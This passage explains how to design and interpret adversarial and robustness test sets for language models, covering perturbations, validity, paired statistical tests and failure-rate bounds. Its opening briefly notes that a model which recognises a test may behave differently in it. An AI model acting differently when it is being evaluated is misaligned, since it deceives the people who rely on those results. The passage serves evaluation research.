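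Models rarely recognise replayed conversations as tests, which is an advantage because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from each of several traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real or replayed conversations.

Ordinary traffic and replays of it can't replace tests with determined attackers. A replay regenerates only one reply, so it doesn't show what an attacker would try after a refusal. Rare failures are also easy to miss. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but an attacker who knows how to cause it may need only one conversation.

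## How to build and read an adversarial test set

Suppose a company has a model that totals the orders in customers' emails, and wants to know whether irrelevant details mislead it. Its staff could write a hundred emails with irrelevant remarks, such as that some of the kiwis are small, and count how many totals the model gets right. They would have to decide what claim they are testing, and which emails it covers, before they could interpret that count. A test could refute the claim that irrelevant remarks rarely change the model's totals in English emails from existing customers, but "the model is robust" is too vague to refute because it specifies neither the changes nor the inputs.

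Construct validity is how well a test's score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are rough because reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately.

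Bean and colleagues applied their checklist to GSM8K, the test set on which the kiwi problem is based. They judged it generally valid for school mathematics, but wanted more clarity when people extend the results to "logical reasoning". They suggested adding reworded questions, a set of held-back items and an analysis of the errors.

### Four criteria for a benchmark

Bowman and Dahl proposed four criteria for tests of language understanding, and in 2021 they believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad task met them all:

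1. A model that does well should be robust on that task and kind of text. The items therefore have to cover the full range of language and skills involved, without patterns that let a model succeed by a shortcut.
2. The answers should be correct and unambiguous.
3. The test should have enough items, or hard enough ones, to detect any difference between models that matters.
4. The test should reveal harmful social biases and should not reward models for having them. Bowman and Dahl suggest running separate bias tests alongside the main one.

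Choosing items that a model fails helps with the third criterion, because a hard test needs fewer items to separate models. It works against the first, because it can remove from the test whole skills that the target model has already mastered. It also gives developers an incentive to build models that Bowman and Dahl call "different without being better". Such a model can top the ranking while making as many errors as the target, because its errors are different and the test leaves out most of the items that would reveal them.

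### Sampling real inputs

Next, the company's staff can read a random sample of real emails and record the faults they find. If 40 of 500 emails contain an irrelevant figure, the share is 8%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 11%. A fault that appears in none of the 500 could still occur in up to about 0.6% of emails.

Few benchmark makers sample this way. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for at least some items, and 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets. Such datasets can have hidden peculiarities. For example, AIME, a mathematics competition without calculators, uses numbers that are easy to work with, so AIME scores may not predict how a model handles larger ones.

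Bowman and Dahl point out that natural data has weaknesses too. People ask a product only for what they think it can do, so customers who have learned that the model mishandles returns may stop mentioning them. The sample therefore goes out of date when a better model changes what customers ask. Natural text also mixes language skills with factual knowledge, which makes it a poor test of language understanding alone, though this matters less to a company that only wants its error rate.

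### Writing and altering the items

The staff can now write emails containing the faults they found, or add those faults to real emails. Each email with a fault needs a version without it, so that the staff can tell errors caused by the fault from errors the model would have made anyway. Any numbers they add should be about as large as the originals, because otherwise harder arithmetic could explain a drop in accuracy.

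Two studies of typos may alter different letters in different shares of the words, so their results are hard to compare. *perturber*, the IBM software service that offers 68 ways to change a text, gives each change a fixed name, definition and settings. Each call applies one change. Repeating a call with the same text, settings and random seed gives the same result, except where a language model does the rewriting. The catalogue includes a control that returns the text unchanged.

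Standard definitions make results comparable but not necessarily relevant. The catalogue flags changes that a real user could make without altering the meaning, but these include swapping letters for look-alikes from other alphabets, which few customers would do. The changes also don't always preserve the meaning. A language model used as a judge rated all the sampled formatting changes as preserving it, but only 74% of the word-level changes. The same judge accepted a rewrite that turned a question beginning "What is the capital of France" into one beginning "Why did the capital of France".

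The strength of a change matters as well as its type. Chen and colleagues criticise the usual practice of running one attack and reporting how many items the model still gets right. In their "model-centric" evaluation, they test eight kinds of change separately, each at several strengths, with at least 100 altered versions of every item at each strength. The average score is the share of versions the model gets right, while the worst-case score is the share of items for which it gets every version right. Under strong changes, most models' worst-case scores are close to zero, so the average is often better for comparing models.

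To combine the results, let $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ be the scores from the strongest change to the mildest. Then $V_1=\theta_1$ and

$$V_t=\beta V_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\theta_t .$$

The final score is $V_n$. If a model scores 20, 60 and 90 and $\beta$ is 0.5, $V_n$ is 65, while the plain average is about 57. Chen and colleagues give mild changes more weight because strong ones more often make the item invalid. When they had people check the output of three attacks, only 20.0% to 31.5% of the altered texts were valid. They recommend a smaller $\beta$ for high-stakes uses, to emphasise strong changes, but in their formula a smaller $\beta$ gives them less weight.

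The weights don't reflect how often customers make each change, and they only reduce the effect of invalid items. Removing those items and publishing the score at each strength would be more informative.

### Checking answers without seeing the model's

The people who check the emails should work out the totals themselves, without seeing the intended answer or any model's reply, because knowing what a model answered may bias how they judge doubtful cases. If they get altered and unaltered emails in random order, their results also show how much the changes affect people's answers.

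Careful people will still disagree about some items. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some officials have argued that it does. Test makers can discard such items, accept several answers, or ask the model to predict what share of people would give each answer.

Discarding ambiguous emails gives a cleaner score, but real customers write them. The company could put these emails in a separate set and score whether the model asks a question or states its assumption.

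All this checking is easier on a small set of the kind Bowman recommends. He argues that small sets have become safer to use because developers now fine-tune a model's settings less for each test, so they are less likely to fit a small set by accident. He would use well-trained people from varied backgrounds to capture variation in language, and experts to help isolate the skills being tested.

### Rules to settle before testing

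Some decisions, such as which items to exclude, can bias the result if researchers make them after seeing the scores. Suppose a model fails 20 of 100 altered emails, and the researchers reread only those 20 and drop half of them as ambiguous. The score rises from 80% to 89%. If half of the 80 correct items are equally ambiguous, dropping those too would return the score to 80%. A rule such as "keep an item only if four of five people reach the same answer" avoids this problem if the researchers apply it to every item before running the model.

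They can also decide in advance how large a difference would matter. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of sensitivity to option order, set a significance level of 1% and a minimum effect of 5 percentage points before computing the results of its fixes.

If many of the errors from several models involve returned goods, the staff could write a representative set of emails about returns. They should keep the emails that models answer correctly, because AFLite distorted scores and rankings by discarding such items.

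Bowman and Dahl also suggest adversarial competitions, in which people try to find valid errors in each of several systems. If writers need 5 attempts per error for one model and 50 for another, that difference is informative, but a test set containing only the successful attempts would not show it.

Test makers should also keep a random sample of items unpublished. If a model later does much better on the public items than on the unpublished ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public items or close copies. Running the unpublished items on a company's servers reveals them to that company, so they need replacing too.

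Bean and colleagues note that a test can become less useful even if nobody trains on it, because researchers keep the methods that happen to raise scores on it. One reason to retire a test set is a large gap between scores on its public items and scores on held-back items. Another is that every current model passes it, though developers can still use such a set to check that an old fault has not returned.

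### How much a score can vary by chance

The items in a test are a sample of those its makers could have written or collected. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score $s$ on $n$ independent right-or-wrong items as

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

A score of 90% on 100 items has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 84% to 96%.

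Intervals calculated this way are too narrow for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 100-item tests and found that only 92.5% of the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value. The formula also gives a standard error of zero for a perfect score, as if no uncertainty remained. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs from 83% to 94% for 90 right answers out of 100 and from 96% to 100% for a perfect score.

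Related items increase the uncertainty. Suppose the 100 items are five versions each of 20 templates, and a model always gets all five versions right or all five wrong. The test then has only 20 independent results, and the standard error is 6.7 points instead of 3. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases much as Długosz and colleagues handled templates, by resampling whole questions.

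Altered items and their unaltered partners need a paired test. Suppose the company tests 200 emails in both forms:

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 164 | 16 |
| Original wrong | 4 | 16 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. McNemar's test uses only the pairs with different results. With $b=16$ losses and $c=4$ gains, the version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives

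$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{11^2}{20}=6.05 .$$

This is above 3.84, the cutoff for significance at the 5% level, and corresponds to a p-value of about 0.014. A test that treated the two sets of emails as unrelated would give a p-value of about 0.07 and miss the effect. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) calls an unpaired test of the same documents under different prompts "both invalid and less powerful".

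The number of changed answers matters as much as the drop in accuracy. With 24 losses and 12 gains, accuracy would also fall by 6 points, but $\chi^2$ would be only 3.36. Two averages are not enough to run this test, so test makers should publish the result for every item. The critics in ICLR Blogposts did not have these results for GSM-Symbolic.

The same reasoning shows how large a test needs to be. If two sets of results differ on a share $d$ of $n$ items, the smallest difference in accuracy that a paired test at the 5% level will detect 80% of the time is roughly

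$$2.8\sqrt{d/n}.$$

This simplifies a formula in Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. If results differ on 10% of items, a test with 200 items can detect a difference of about 6 points, and one with 2,000 items can detect a difference of about 2 points. Kotawala found that 11 of 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard had too few items to detect the gap shown. Subsets of a test have fewer items, so they can detect only larger gaps. *PolyRoute* (2026) has about 26 items per language and does not rank systems within a language because even a 30-point gap could go undetected.

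Improvements are especially hard to measure when models are already very accurate. Going from 80% to 81% and going from 98% to 98.1% both remove 5% of a model's errors. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect the first improvement, and that the second takes a hundred times as many. The hundredfold figure is right if the two models disagree equally often in both cases. But models with fewer errors usually disagree less, and if the disagreement rate $d$ also falls by a factor of ten, the second comparison needs only about ten times as many items.

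### When a test finds no failures

If a model makes no errors on $n$ random, independent items, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about $3/n$. A model that handles 300 emails without a mistake could therefore still have an error rate of about 1%. At that rate, a service that handles a million emails a day would make 10,000 mistakes daily.

An upper limit on the failure rate applies only to the population the sample came from. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports no failures in 604 cases, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5%, and states that this limit holds only for the mixture of cases it tested.

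A developer may also want to know how likely the next request is to produce a new kind of failure. The Good–Turing estimate, an old method from the study of animal species, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 random requests, the chance that the next request produces a new kind is roughly 1.2%.

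Developers often check such an estimate repeatedly and stop testing when it looks good, which makes them more likely to stop on a value that is low by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper limit that stays valid however often developers check it, so they can stop testing once it falls below a chosen threshold. The method assumes that the way the system is used does not change, and it counts a trivial new failure the same as a disastrous one.

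### The cost of natural samples

Critics of natural sampling can object that real messages come without answers, contain private information and rarely include the failures that matter most.

The cost of labelling depends on the question the test set is meant to answer. If three people each spend five minutes on each of 300 emails, the work takes 75 hours, or $1,125 at the $15 an hour that Bowman and Dahl assume. Experts would cost several times more. If the model gets 5% of the emails wrong, the standard error is about 1.3 points, which is precise enough for many decisions. Bowman and Dahl estimate that labelling 500,000 items with ten judgments each would cost more than $1 million, but only a comparison of very similar models would need a set that large.

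Privacy is a harder problem. Staff who already have permission to read the emails can label them inside the company and publish only the counts. They can then write new emails with the same faults for outsiders to use. Outsiders would still have to trust the counts. Customers who consent to having their emails used may also differ from those who don't. Anyone can use WildChat and similar collections, but the people whose conversations they contain may have little in common with the company's customers.

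Random samples are also inefficient for finding rare faults. If one email in a thousand contains a misleading clause, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one. The staff could instead search 100,000 emails for likely cases and test the model on what they find. If they find 100 and the model gets half of them wrong, those 50 errors add 0.05 percentage points to its overall error rate. The search will miss some cases, so people also need to read a random sample of the emails it rejected.

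Li and colleagues extend their method so that a developer can sample from a mix of tasks that differs from real use, provided the difference is known, and can replace some of the human labels with labels from a cheap automatic judge.

### What each score supports

The table assumes that people have checked the answers and that the set is large enough for the score to be reasonably precise.

| Type of set | Score | What it supports | What it does not support |
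|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed | High | The model copes with these changes at the strengths tested | It copes with other changes, combinations of changes or attackers |
| Perturbed | Low, with high scores on the unaltered partners | These changes cause errors | Such errors are common in use |
| Filtered | High | The model can answer items that the target models failed | It makes fewer errors overall than the target models |
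| Filtered | Low | The remaining items are hard for this model, perhaps because it resembles a target | It lacks the ability in general, or has a high error rate in use |
| Contrast | High on whole groups | The model can make the distinctions tested | It uses no other shortcuts |
| Contrast | Low on whole groups, and lower than independent errors would produce | The model probably relies on a shortcut that ignores these distinctions | Real requests often depend on them |
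| Naturally sampled | High | The error rate is low for the population and period sampled | Rare or severe failures are absent, or use will stay the same |
| Naturally sampled | Low | The model often fails on that population | Any particular weakness is the cause |

If a model's developer has trained it on a perturbed or contrast set, its results on that set support weaker conclusions than the table suggests. For safety tests, Yu and colleagues recommend describing a result as an "observed frequency" rather than the probability of harm, and the same wording suits other constructed sets.

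Comparing scores can also guide the next round of testing. If the company's model does well on altered emails but badly on a random sample of real ones, the staff should read the real failures and look for faults they haven't tested. If it does badly on altered emails but well on real ones, the tested faults may be rare or milder in real emails. The staff can check by separately scoring the real emails that contain those faults.
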